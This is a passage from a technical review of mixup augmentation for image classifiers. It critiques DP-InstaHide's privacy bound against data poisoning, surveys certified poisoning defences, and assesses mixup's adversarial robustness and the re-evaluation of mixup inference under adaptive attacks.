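The paper's abstract states that mixing k images gives a guarantee "at least k times stronger" than a naive private method. The bound T/(kσ) does shrink by a factor of k, but the last step of its proof replaces k/n with 1, as if every blend contained the image in question. The exact formula behaves differently, as the table shows by giving ε_DP for T = n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The last column is for the classical method, which adds noise to each image once without mixing and has ε_DP = 1/σ.

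| Noise scale σ | Images per blend | Exact formula | Looser bound T/(kσ) | Classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.72 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.14 | 12,500 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 18,250 | 500,000 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 45 | 125,000 | 10 |

Mixing four images improves the exact guarantee by a factor of only 1.5 at σ = 1, but by a factor of about 400 at σ = 0.1. The improvement is larger at σ = 0.1 because the random draws weaken the guarantee much more there. The same image could be drawn repeatedly by chance, and this strict form of differential privacy must hold even for unlikely events. Averaging reduces how much each draw weakens the guarantee.

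The classical method does better in every row. This is true for any k and any σ when T = n. The exponential function is convex, so

1 − k/n + (k/n)·e^(1/(kσ)) ≥ e^(1/(nσ))

and therefore ε_DP ≥ T/(nσ), which is 1/σ when T = n. Borgnia and colleagues remark that their theorem gives the classical result at k = 1, but the bound T/(kσ) does so only when T = 1, that is, when the defender produces a single training example.

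A different design does reduce ε_DP by a factor of k. If the defender divides the dataset into separate groups of k images and makes one blend from each group, every image affects only one blend, and ε_DP falls to 1/(kσ). However, this leaves only n/k training examples. Using each image in k blends would restore the full number, but ε_DP would return to 1/σ.

### The guarantee at the noise actually used

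If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image runs from 0 to 1, a black image and a white one are 3,072 apart in ℓ1 distance, whereas the theorem allows a distance of 1. To apply the theorem, one has to divide the images by 3,072, and the noise shrinks with them. In the experiments, a typical noise scale was 16/255 per pixel value, so

σ = (16/255) / 3,072 ≈ 0.00002

With T = n = 50,000, the exact formula then gives an ε_DP of about 2.4 billion for k = 1 and 610 million for k = 4. At this noise level, mixing makes ε_DP about k times smaller, but a factor of e^(610 million) puts no practical limit on a poisoner. Real photographs lie closer together than an all-black and an all-white image, which helps a little, but if the largest distance were 500, ε_DP would still be about 99 million for k = 4. For ε_DP to be as low as 1, the noise scale would have to be at least 3,072 times the full range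 from black to white.

The guarantee is still weak when the poisoner can change each value by at most 16/255, as in these experiments, and so can't turn a black image white. The noise has the same scale as this maximum change, so each of the 3,072 values can contribute a factor of e. The altered image could make a particular output up to e^3,072 times more likely if used alone, and up to e^768 times more likely in a four-image blend.

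The paper's plot of ε_DP shows much smaller numbers. In Borgnia and colleagues' first workshop version, also from 2021, the plot's axis runs from about 5 to 5 million. Those values fit a calculation that uses the pixel noise as σ without dividing by 3,072. With pixel noise of 16/255, this calculation would give about 256,000 for k = 1, 211 for k = 4 and 51 for k = 8. Even an ε_DP of 51 would give far too weak a guarantee, since e⁵¹ is about 10²².

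The plot also assumes T = n, or one pass through the data, but the networks trained for 40 passes. If each pass used fresh blends, as mixup normally does, ε_DP would be 40 times larger again.

In 2022 Borgnia and colleagues published another workshop version with a more modest abstract. In it they still claim a guarantee at least k times stronger, but they call it "a strong foundation for building defenses against poisoning" and no longer say that augmentation nullifies poisoning attacks.

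### Adding noise in practice

The noise did help in the experiments. Borgnia and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against an adaptive gradient-matching attacker with the same limits as before. They combined mixup, CutMix and MaxUp with Laplace noise at scales from 2/255 to 32/255. Adding noise of scale 16/255 to MaxUp reduced the attack's success rate from 20% of trials to zero.

If this test also used only 20 trials, the attack's true success rate might not be zero. The noise also increases the error on clean images. In the plot that compares these combinations, that error runs from about 10% to 30%, up from about 8% for the undefended network. For mixup with noise, the plotted attack success rates run from roughly 20% to 90%, so this combination apparently never stopped the attack completely.

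Noise this large probably works by masking the poison. Laplace noise with a scale of 16 brightness steps has a standard deviation of about 23 steps, while the attacker can change a value by at most 16. In later trials, Liu and colleagues stopped the attack with random noise alone, so mixing may not be essential.

According to Borgnia and colleagues, the theory predicts the success of mixup with noise "surprisingly well". The attack's success and the calculated ε_DP both fall as the noise and the number of images increase, but this would happen for any defence that weakens the poison. The theorem also covers neither CutMix nor MaxUp, so it does not apply to the strongest result. MaxUp is especially hard to include because it selects images by their loss on a network that the poison has already influenced.

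### Certificates from voting

Other methods give usable guarantees, but only against small numbers of poisoned training examples. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system is guaranteed to classify correctly under any attack within the stated limit.

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, splits the training set into N separate parts, trains one network on each and predicts the class with the most votes. An added or removed image affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With R such changes, the leading class can lose at most R votes and the runner-up can gain at most R. If 60 of 100 networks vote "otter" and 30 vote "dog", fourteen changes leave "otter" ahead by at least 46 to 44, whichever images the attacker adds or removes.

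Even a unanimous vote fails once the attacker controls half of the networks, so 100 networks can never certify a prediction against 50 or more poisons. The attacks on CIFAR-10 used 500 poisons. To certify any prediction against that many, the defender would need more than 1,000 networks, each trained on fewer than 50 images.

Randomised smoothing uses noise instead of separate parts. The defender trains many networks with random noise in the data or the training process and takes the most common prediction. If one class wins by a wide enough margin and the poison can shift the probabilities by only a limited amount, the poison can't change the prediction. DP-InstaHide uses similar noise but trains a single network, so it has no vote margin to certify a particular prediction.

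*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the two approaches to cover backdoors, including the change to the test image. The method tracks a whole curve instead of a single ε_DP. For each value of ε, the curve δ(ε) gives the smallest δ for which the weaker definition of differential privacy holds. If N networks vote and the defender also adds noise to the test image, then R changes to the training set give

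δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε)

where δ_b is the curve for the test noise alone. With two classes, a prediction is safe if its share of the vote minus δ(0) is still above one half. For example, let N = 100 and R = 10, and let the attacker's change to the test image be half as large as the standard deviation of Gaussian test noise. Then δ_b(0) is about 0.20 and δ(0) about 0.28. A class with 80% of the vote keeps at least 52%, so the backdoor fails.

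The same paper certifies networks trained with noisy gradients, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The defender has to train many such networks to estimate the probabilities, and the guarantee weakens with each pass through the data. The paper points out that a 2023 certificate for this kind of training overlooked that several poisons together can shift a gradient further than one can.

Recent certified accuracies can look high on tasks with few training images. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts pretrained models that link images and text to new classes, using a few labelled examples. On CIFAR-FS, a dataset for this kind of task, its method certified 96% accuracy against three poisoned examples. The paper describes this as 60% better than partition aggregation, which implies about 60% accuracy for the older method. On a set of bird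 photographs, the figures were 84% and 66%. The certificate covers only the images used to adapt the model, so poison in the much larger pretraining data could still affect it.

### Bounding the training itself

Splitting the data isn't always worthwhile. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) compares single models with ensembles at telling handwritten 1s from 7s when an attacker can change only the labels. A single kernel regression model still had almost 80% certified accuracy at the number of changed labels where the best ensemble's reached zero. Such a model is simple enough to analyse directly, and it learns from all the data.

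Direct analysis can also be much faster. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a range that must contain each network weight after every training step, whatever the attacker does within the limit. For changed labels on handwritten digits, this took a few seconds, while partition aggregation took about 20 hours to train roughly 3,000 networks at 0.4 minutes each. The ranges grow too wide when there are many classes, so the images first had to be compressed to 32 numbers each.

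*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss of precision by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its exact solution is the worst possible attack, so the guarantee is as tight as possible. Sosnin and colleagues achieved exact certification only for small linear models because the computation is so demanding, and each certificate applies to one starting point and one order of the training data.

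## Does mixup training alone resist adversarial images?

The certificates in the previous section mostly limit what an attacker can achieve by changing the training data. If an attacker instead alters an image given to a trained classifier, the only defence is the robustness that the network acquired in training. The original mixup paper claimed that mixup adds some of this robustness without slowing training. Mixup does help against single-step attacks, but most of the benefit disappears against ten-step attacks.

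### The original claim

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two in the standard way and one with mixup. They attacked the networks with FGSM and with a ten-step version of it, changing each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels. In the white-box tests, they computed the perturbations using the gradients of the network under attack. In the transfer tests, they computed the perturbations on one standard network and used them against the other two networks.

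| Attack | Top-1 error, standard training | Top-1 error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Transferred, FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Transferred, ten steps | 57.3% | 40.9% |

The white-box FGSM result seems reliable, because the CutMix paper reports nearly the same gain from mixup on a ResNet-50. The model's accuracy under FGSM was 8.2% with standard training, 24.4% with mixup and 31.0% with CutMix.

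The original paper describes the mixup network as "2.7 times more robust" to white-box FGSM in terms of top-1 error, but the ratio of the two networks' errors is only 1.2. The 2.7 comes from dividing their accuracies, 24.8% by 9.3%. For the ten-step attack, the same calculation (0.4% divided by 0.1%) would make the mixup network four times more robust, although it misclassifies 99.6% of the images.

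Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither network withstands the white-box ten-step attack. Mixup did worse under this attack on a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest guesses. The error was 95.8% with mixup and 93.4% with standard training.

### Expanding the mixup loss

Why would training on blends help against FGSM at all? A different group, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, answered this by comparing the mixup loss with the loss on attacked images. Their robustness result covers two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = 0. The network outputs one number f(x), which is positive when it predicts class 1. The probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss is

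ℓ(f(x), y) = log(1 + e^f(x)) − y·f(x)

This loss is linear in y, so the loss on a blend x̃ of two images splits into λ·ℓ(f(x̃), y₁) + (1−λ)·ℓ(f(x̃), y₂). The two terms have the same average because both images are random and λ has the same distribution as 1−λ. The average loss is therefore the average of 2λ·ℓ(f(x̃), y₁). The factor 2λ averages 1, so it only gives more weight to large values of λ, which changes the distribution of λ from Beta(α, α) to Beta(α+1, α).

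Mixup is thus equivalent, on average, to a kind of noise. It takes an image x, moves it a fraction a = 1−λ of the way towards a random training image r, and keeps the original label y:

L_mix = average of ℓ( f(x + a·(r − x)), y )

The average of a under the new distribution is α/(2α+1), which is 1/3 at α = 1. Expanding the loss in powers of a, up to a², gives

L_mix ≈ L_standard + output term + slope term + curvature term

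output term = E[a] · average of (p − y)·∇f(x)·(r − x)

slope term = ½·E[a²] · average of p(1−p)·[∇f(x)·(r − x)]²

curvature term = ½·E[a²] · average of (p − y)·(r − x)ᵀ∇²f(x)(r − x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the image, and ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives. The curvature term is zero for a linear model. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so networks built from them are piecewise linear and their curvature term is also zero almost everywhere.

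The slope term is never negative and grows with the square of the slope in the directions of other training images, so training with mixup favours functions that are flat in those directions.

The output term is easiest to understand if the images are centred, so that the average image is zero. The average of r − x over all partners is then −x. For a linear model, or a ReLU network without constant offsets, ∇f(x)·x equals f(x). If the network also classifies x correctly, p − y and f(x) have opposite signs, and the output term becomes

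E[a] · average of |p − y|·|f(x)|

where |f(x)| = ‖∇f(x)‖·‖x‖·|cos(∇f(x), x)|. The output term therefore penalises long gradients, but only to the extent that they point along the image or directly away from it. A network can make this term small by turning its gradient at right angles to the image, without becoming any flatter.

### The robustness theorem

Now consider an attacker who can move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to η. For a linear model f(x) = θ·x, the worst loss within that distance is, to second order,

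ℓ + η·|p − y|·‖θ‖ + ½·η²·p(1−p)·‖θ‖²

Both additions resemble terms in the mixup loss. The output term is at least as large as the addition in η, provided that η is no larger than E[a]·‖x‖·|cos(θ, x)| for every training image. Under the same condition, the slope term is at least as large as the addition in η², because the average of [θ·(r − x)]² over centred partners is at least (θ·x)², and E[a²] is at least E[a]².

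The theorem of Zhang and colleagues follows from this comparison. It assumes a linear model that classifies every training image correctly. It also assumes that each image has a length of at least c_x·√d, where d is the number of values in the image. The second-order mixup loss is then at least as large as the second-order adversarial loss for all attacks of length up to ε_mix·√d, where

ε_mix = R · c_x · E[1−λ]

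R is the smallest value of |cos(θ, x)| over the training images, and the average uses the Beta(α+1, α) distribution. If an attacker changes each of d values by at most ε, the length of the change is at most ε·√d. We can therefore compare ε_mix directly with a limit on each pixel value, such as 8/255.

For an example, take α = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose that they typically differ from the average image by 0.25. Setting c_x = 0.25 is generous, because the image with the least contrast determines c_x. The protected radius is then

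ε_mix = R × 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.083·R

or about 21·R brightness steps. To reach 8/255, R would have to be 0.38. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, have an average |cos| of only about 0.014, which would give a radius of 0.3 brightness steps. The weights of a trained model are not random, but R is the worst alignment among all training images, so a single badly aligned image is enough to make the radius tiny. Changing α makes little difference. The average of 1−λ is 1/7 at α = 0.2, the value used for ResNet-101 on ImageNet, and never exceeds 1/2.

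Zhang and colleagues measured R on artificial data with 100 points in ten dimensions. In a small ReLU network, R rose from 0.00002 before training to 0.061 afterwards, and several points had an alignment above 0.8. An R of 0.061 would correspond to 1.3 brightness steps in the image example, but this value is probably too optimistic for images because random directions in ten dimensions already have an average |cos| of about 0.26.

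For a linear model, the term ‖x‖·|cos(θ, x)| in the radius is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. At α = 1, the theorem therefore covers attacks that move an image at most a third of the way to the boundary. Such attacks can't change the prediction for any training image, whichever method produced the model. The theorem bounds how much they can raise the loss, but it doesn't show that mixup moves the boundary further away.

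### What the approximation leaves out

The paper extends the theorem to ReLU networks by replacing θ with the gradient at each image. The extension still requires two classes and a network without constant offsets, and it treats the network as linear around each image. In a deep ReLU network, even a small perturbation can move an image into another linear piece with a different gradient. Unlike FGSM, PGD can follow such changes. The paper claims only that mixup helps against small attacks, which are mostly single-step, and leaves PGD to future work.

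The expansion in powers of a may also be inaccurate, because a is often far from zero. At α = 1, a quarter of the moves in the rewritten loss go at least halfway to the other image. Zhang and colleagues checked the approximation with logistic regression and a two-layer network on a simple two-dimensional dataset, and the approximate and exact losses stayed close throughout training. This supports the expansion of the mixup loss in two dimensions, but does not test the similar approximation of a deep image classifier's loss under attack.

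The slope term also depends on how much the images vary in each direction. Natural images differ mostly in broad areas of light and colour and much less in fine pixel noise. If the images vary 100 times less in one direction than in another, the slope term penalises the same steepness 10,000 times less in that direction. An attacker who can choose any direction can use one in which the images hardly vary.

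Smaller gradients alone do not make a classifier robust. Suppose that the correct class leads by 10 points in a standard network's raw scores, and that an attack reduces this lead by 400 points per unit of ε. The attack succeeds at ε = 0.025, or about 6 brightness steps. If mixup divides all the scores by five, the lead is 2 points and the attack reduces it by 80 per unit of ε, so it still succeeds at ε = 0.025. Mixup does lower confidence, so it would make the network more robust only if it reduced the gradients by a larger factor than the correct class's lead.

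### When the data make a difference

The effect of mixup on a classifier depends on how the training examples are arranged. In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) worked out which classifier minimises the mixup loss when the network is flexible enough to represent that classifier.

They proved that this classifier assigns a point to class i when every line between training images that passes through the point has one end in class i and the point lies closer to that end. Such a point can be as far from class i as half the distance between class i and the nearest other class, so mixup can produce wide margins. They illustrated this with two interlocking half-moons of points in a plane. A standard network separated the moons with an almost straight boundary, while the mixup network learned a curved one that followed their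 shape.

The theorem applies only to points on the lines between training points. In a plane, these lines cover much of the space around the training points, but they fill none of the space around CIFAR-10 images, so an adversarial perturbation will almost always move an image off them.

In one high-dimensional setting, mixup provably makes no difference to robustness. Chidambaram and colleagues considered a linear model with two classes and n training points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. If d is greater than 10·n·ln n + n − 1, then with probability at least 1 − 2/n, mixup and standard training produce weights that point in the same direction. Any difference in the weights' length doesn't affect decisions, so the same perturbations fool both models. A bound on the adversarial loss can therefore hold for a mixup model that is no more robust than a standard one. CIFAR-10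 images have 3,072 dimensions, for which the condition allows only about 70 training points, so the result does not directly describe training on CIFAR-10.

Mixup can make a network misclassify its own training data. In the simplest example, three points lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. Blends of the outer points are often close to the middle point but have the outer class's label. With α = 32, a small network gave the middle point a 60% probability of being in the wrong class, compared with 16% at α = 1.

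This conflict does not seem to occur in ordinary image datasets. Chidambaram and colleagues found that blends of CIFAR-10 images were far from images of other classes. A ResNet-18 trained almost entirely on half-and-half blends classified the original training images with an accuracy within one percentage point of that from standard training. A failure to learn the unmixed images therefore can't explain poor robustness.

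### More steps and better controls

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, ran a stronger test on CIFAR-10 while developing a method that also mixes images at test time. Their ResNet-50, trained for 200 epochs with mixup at α = 1, had 93.8% accuracy on clean images. PGD attacks on 1,000 test images, at a limit of 8/255, cut its accuracy to 3.6% after 10 steps, 3.2% after 50 and 3.1% after 200. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy at this limit. On CIFAR-100, the mixup network's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 5.2% after 200 steps.

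The 3.1% accuracy probably still overstates the network's robustness. Pang and colleagues also ran a targeted version of PGD, which tries to make the network choose one particular wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, yet the targeted attack left accuracy at 1% or less on both datasets. The untargeted attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 2% of the CIFAR-10 images and 4% of the CIFAR-100 images.

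These results show that a mixup network isn't robust at 8/255, but they don't compare it with a standard network. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues made that comparison at several perturbation limits in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They pointed out that earlier studies had always combined mixup or CutMix with classical augmentation, such as flips and rotations, and had usually augmented a fixed share of the training images. It was therefore unclear how much of the reported robustness came from mixing.

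The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, applying each kind of augmentation to between 10% and 100% of the images, and averaged three runs for each setting. They then attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD. In the main tests, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, because with larger limits it fooled nearly every network completely. At 8/255, it fooled more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images under every augmentation.

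Used alone, both mixup and CutMix made the networks clearly less robust than no augmentation, and robustness fell further as the share of mixed images increased. Classical augmentation alone made the networks much more robust, and networks trained with both classical augmentation and mixing were also more robust than those trained with neither. However, the paper's summary rates classical augmentation alone as a strong improvement and its combinations with mixup and CutMix as slight ones, so adding mixing seems to have removed some of the benefit.

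These results also cast doubt on the idea that mixup makes the classifier smoother near test images. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues sampled random points at a fixed small distance from each test image and measured how often the prediction changed, which they call the classifier's roughness. Roughness was high for mixup and CutMix and low for classical augmentation, and the rougher networks were also easier to attack. The original mixup paper had found smaller gradients on the lines between training images. Both findings can be true, since a function can be smooth along those lines and rough in other directions.

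Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also looked for a cause in the mixed images. They compared augmented images with two artificial collections from earlier research, one containing patterns that a robust network relies on and the other containing patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to a person. About 53% of mixup images had their nearest neighbour in the second collection, compared with 13% of classically augmented images. This might explain why mixup networks are easy to fool, but the measure doesn't track robustness closely. Mixup combined with classical augmentation scored only 9%, even though it gave less robust networks than classical augmentation alone.

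### Limits smaller than one brightness step

If mixup protects against very small perturbations, as the theorem suggests, a test at tiny perturbation limits should show it. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on face recognition, provides such a test. The researchers mainly studied attacks that reconstruct the faces in a network's training data. Mixup worked well against those, reducing one attack's success rate from 86% to 11%. They then used AutoAttack to measure how much this protection reduced adversarial robustness.

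The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on two collections of celebrity photographs, with and without mixup at α = 2.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation limits of 0.0005 and 0.0025 correspond to 0.13 and 0.64 brightness steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Changes that small would be lost if the attacker had to save the result as an ordinary image file.

| Network and dataset | Standard, ε = 0.0005 | Mixup, ε = 0.0005 | Standard, ε = 0.0025 | Mixup, ε = 0.0025 |
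|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 84.7% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121, FaceScrub | 94.5% | 85.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 70.7% | 58.9% | 3.7% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121, CelebA | 84.3% | 73.7% | 18.7% | 0% |

Mixup reduced robust accuracy in every case, by about 9 to 12 points at the smaller limit. Even at a limit of 0.00001, the mixup networks were 0.7 to 3.3 points worse. Lower accuracy on clean images can't explain all of this, because the DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub was slightly more accurate on clean images with mixup than without it (97.8% against 97.1%) but still 8.7 points less accurate under attack.

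The robust and clean accuracies were apparently measured on different images. The standard DenseNet-121 scored 98.9% on FaceScrub at the smallest perturbation limit, which is higher than its clean accuracy and would be impossible on the same images. The comparison between training methods is still useful if both were tested on the same attacked images.

Mixup may reduce robustness because it moves classes closer together and spreads each one out in the network's feature space, so a smaller perturbation can make the network confuse them. On FaceScrub, mixup reduced the average distance between different people in the ResNet-152's feature space from 0.48 to 0.37, and increased the distance between photographs of the same person from 0.10 to 0.20. Zhang and colleagues use these measurements to explain the resistance to reconstruction, so the connection to the loss of robustness is only a guess.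 The effect might also be smaller on broader classes, such as CIFAR-10's cats and trucks, which are easier to tell apart than faces.

### Is it gradient masking?

Mixup's success against FGSM and failure against ten steps looks like gradient masking, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Mixup makes networks less confident, so it should not cause gradient masking through overconfidence, as happened in Croce and Hein's example. The transfer tests in the original paper don't point to severe masking either. If mixup had ruined the network's gradients, perturbations made with another network's gradients might have caused more errors than those made with its own. FGSM caused errors on 75.2% of images when it used the mixup network's own gradients and on 46.0% when it used those of a standard network.

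The gradients must also be usable, because the ten-step attack follows them and succeeds almost every time. A more likely explanation is that a single gradient is a poor guide over the whole distance FGSM covers. If the function bends, the best direction at the original image may no longer be the best halfway through the step, but an attack that recalculates its direction can adjust. In this milder sense mixup does hide adversarial examples from FGSM, and the targeted attack of Pang and colleagues suggests it hides a few from ordinary PGD too.

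Mixup might also remove some adversarial examples while leaving enough for a strong attack to find. Robust accuracy can't show this, because one surviving adversarial example per image reduces it to zero. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, therefore measured how rare adversarial perturbations are. They start with a random pattern that raises or lowers every pixel value by the full limit. The attacker may then choose the direction of change for m randomly selected values, while the rest stay fixed. The sparsity is the smallest m at which PGD succeeds, averaged over many patterns and images. A higher sparsity means that the attacker needs to control more values.

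They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. Without adversarial training, every network had a robust accuracy of zero, but the sparsity varied:

| Training | Sparsity at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 56.8 |
| CutMix | 50.8 |
| Random crops and resizing | 64.0 |
| Mixup | 71.1 |
| RICAP (a mosaic of four images) | 105 |
| Adversarial training | 277 |

The figure for adversarial training covers only the images on which the attack still worked. If adversarial patterns were scattered at random, a sparsity of s would mean that roughly one pattern in 2ˢ fools the network. Mixup would then make such patterns about 20,000 times rarer, from one in 2⁵⁷ to one in 2⁷¹. But even without mixup they would be too rare to find by guessing, and an attacker who follows gradients finds one with or without it.

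The benefit also depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. Olivier and Raj repeated the test with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. They write that every augmentation except CutMix increased sparsity, but in their table mixup lowered it from 0.180 to 0.157 under this limit. Mixing only half of the images raised it to 0.202.

CutMix's apparent robustness is more suspect. It gave the highest accuracy under FGSM on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it made adversarial patterns more common at 8/255 and hardly changed sparsity under the Euclidean limit. By Olivier and Raj's reasoning, a defence that helps against weak attacks without increasing sparsity probably only makes adversarial examples harder to find. The accuracy and sparsity results come from different datasets and networks, so they don't prove that this happened with CutMix.

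### Transferred attacks

The most useful positive result may be for transferred perturbations. Many attackers can't see the weights of the network they want to fool, so they compute perturbations on a substitute. In the 2017 tests by Zhang and colleagues, mixup raised accuracy by 11 points against transferred FGSM and by 16 points against the transferred ten-step attack. Unlike the white-box gain, this one grew when the attacker took more steps.

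Part of mixup's advantage may come from the choice of substitute. The attacker used a standard ResNet-101, which had the same architecture and training method as the standard network under attack but only the same architecture as the mixup network. Perturbations tend to transfer better between similar networks. More steps can also fit a perturbation more closely to the substitute, which may be why the ten-step attack fooled the mixup network less often than FGSM did.

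An attacker who expects mixup could use a substitute model that was also trained with mixup, and many public models are. A similar change by the attacker undid much of four-image mixup's protection against targeted poisoning. Zhang and colleagues did not test a mixup-trained substitute, so it is unknown how much of mixup's advantage would remain.

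## Mixing the test image with clean images

A network trained with mixup normally classifies each test image unmixed. In CIFAR-10 tests by Pang and colleagues, such a network was only 3.1% accurate under a 200-step PGD attack. They proposed mixup inference, which blends the test image with clean images before the network classifies it. The blending should weaken any adversarial perturbation in the image. Mixup inference raised accuracy considerably in the first tests, but a better attack later removed nearly all of the gain on the strongest model.

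### How mixup inference works

The defender keeps a pool of clean images and fixes the mixing weight λ, usually at 0.5 or 0.6. For each incoming image x:

1. Classify x once, to get a predicted class.
2. Draw a clean image s from the pool.
3. Form the blend λ·x + (1−λ)·s and classify it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new partners, 30 times in the original tests.
5. Average the outputs and choose the class with the highest average.

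If an attacker has added a perturbation δ to a clean image x₀, each blend is

λ·(x₀ + δ) + (1−λ)·s = [λ·x₀ + (1−λ)·s] + λ·δ

Pang and colleagues expected mixing to help in two ways. It shrinks the perturbation to λ·δ, and it moves the perturbation from x₀, the image the attacker computed it for, to the blend in brackets. They thought the second effect would make adaptive attacks harder, because the partner images differ from each other far more than noisy copies of one image do.

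"Mixup Inference: Better Exploiting Mixup to Defend Adversarial Attacks" proposes two rules for choosing the clean images to mix with a test image x. The "predicted label" rule draws them all from the class the network predicted for x. The "other labels" rule draws them evenly from the remaining classes.

### The clean signal shrinks too

Suppose a ten-class network behaves exactly linearly between images, as mixup training is meant to make it do, and correctly classifies a clean picture of a cat. With λ = 0.5, the averaged output under the other-labels rule is 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5/9, or about 0.056, for each of the nine other classes. "Cat" remains the prediction, as it would for any λ above 0.1. Under the predicted-label rule, the images mixed in are also cats, so the output for "cat" stays at 1.

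Suppose an attacker has made the network classify the cat as a dog. The predicted-label rule blends the image only with dogs, so "cat" and "dog" would tie at 0.5 even if blending destroyed the perturbation completely. Under the other-labels rule, no partner is a dog and one in nine is a cat, so without the perturbation "cat" would score 0.556 and "dog" 0. The other-labels rule is therefore better for correcting the prediction. The predicted-label rule is more useful for detecting attacks, because a real dog keeps its high "dog" score when blended with other dogs, while an image misclassified as a dog tends to lose some of it.

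However, blending weakens the image of the cat as much as it weakens the perturbation. Suppose the attack moves a share g of the output from "cat" to "dog". Without mixing, the prediction changes to "dog" once g exceeds 0.5. If halving the perturbation also halves its effect, "dog" gets g/2 and "cat" gets 0.556 − g/2, so the threshold rises only to 0.556 and shrinking the perturbation gains almost nothing. For the defence to work, the perturbation's effect has to fall faster than its size, or the perturbation has to work poorly on the blended image. Both are likely when an oblivious attacker has fitted it to one unmixed image.

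### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested the defence on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same PGD attack at 8/255, which did not account for the mixing. They used one network trained with mixup and another trained with interpolated adversarial training, which uses mixtures of attacked images as well as mixtures of clean ones. They also tried other random changes to the incoming image, tuned to give similar accuracy on clean images.

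| Change to the test image | Mixup network, clean | Mixup network, attacked | Interpolated adversarial training, clean | Interpolated adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 3.1% | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 8.8% | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| Random rotation | 82.0% | 18.2% | 83.4% | 55.9% |
| Random cropping (better of two versions) | 83.3% | 28.3% | 83.9% | 60.3% |
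| Mixup inference, other labels | 83.9% | 18.3% | 84.2% | 63.3% |

Mixup inference raised accuracy under attack by 15 points on the first network and 21 on the second. It lowered clean accuracy by about ten points on the first and 5.5 on the second. An ideally linear network would have lost almost no clean accuracy, since 0.5 is far above 0.056, so real networks are evidently far from linear.

Much of the gain seems to come from changing the image in a way the attacker hadn't planned for. On the mixup network, blending in clean images (mixup inference) did no better than rotating the image at random, and random cropping did clearly better. On the stronger network, mixup inference led cropping by three points, a small margin on 1,000 images. A combined version, which used the predicted-label rule to flag suspicious images and mixed only those images with images from other classes, reached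 30.7% on the mixup network. Training with mixup also contributed, because mixup inference reached only 6.1% on a network with standard training.

### The re-evaluation

Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, under which the stronger network kept roughly 57% accuracy. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, thought this was suspiciously close to the 63.3% accuracy under the oblivious attack. An attack that takes the defence into account should almost always do much better than one that ignores it.

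The appendix of the original paper describes a sound method. The gradient of the averaged output is

∇F_MI(x) = λ · average over s of ∇F(λ·x + (1−λ)·s)

so the attacker can average the gradients over many partners at every step. But when Tramèr and colleagues read the code, they found that it ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. Each run had produced a weak perturbation, and averaging weak perturbations is unlikely to produce a strong one. It can also waste most of the permitted change. If 30 runs each push a pixel up or down by 8 steps at random, their average moves it by only about 1.5 steps. An attack that averages the gradients first and then takes the sign can still use all 8.

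Tramèr and colleagues calculated gradients through the whole defence, including the mixing, with as many partners as it used for a prediction, and drew new partners at each of 50 steps. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same network without mixup inference. A defender would give up 5.5 points of clean accuracy for at most 1.4 points of robustness. Even that gain is doubtful, because they expected more steps or repeated attempts to lower the 43.9% further but did not try them because of the computation required. They did not attack the network trained with mixup alone. Its 18.3% accuracy would probably have fallen too, since that network had only 3.1% accuracy under attack without mixup inference.

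The same mistake can affect the evaluation of any random defence. An attacker who follows the gradient from a single random draw may take a step that is useless for the next draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over m draws r₁, …, r_m of the defence's randomness:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f_{rⱼ}(x)

Mixup inference already averages over many partners, so its gradient was steady enough for Tramèr and colleagues to succeed without extra averaging.

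### What randomness contributes

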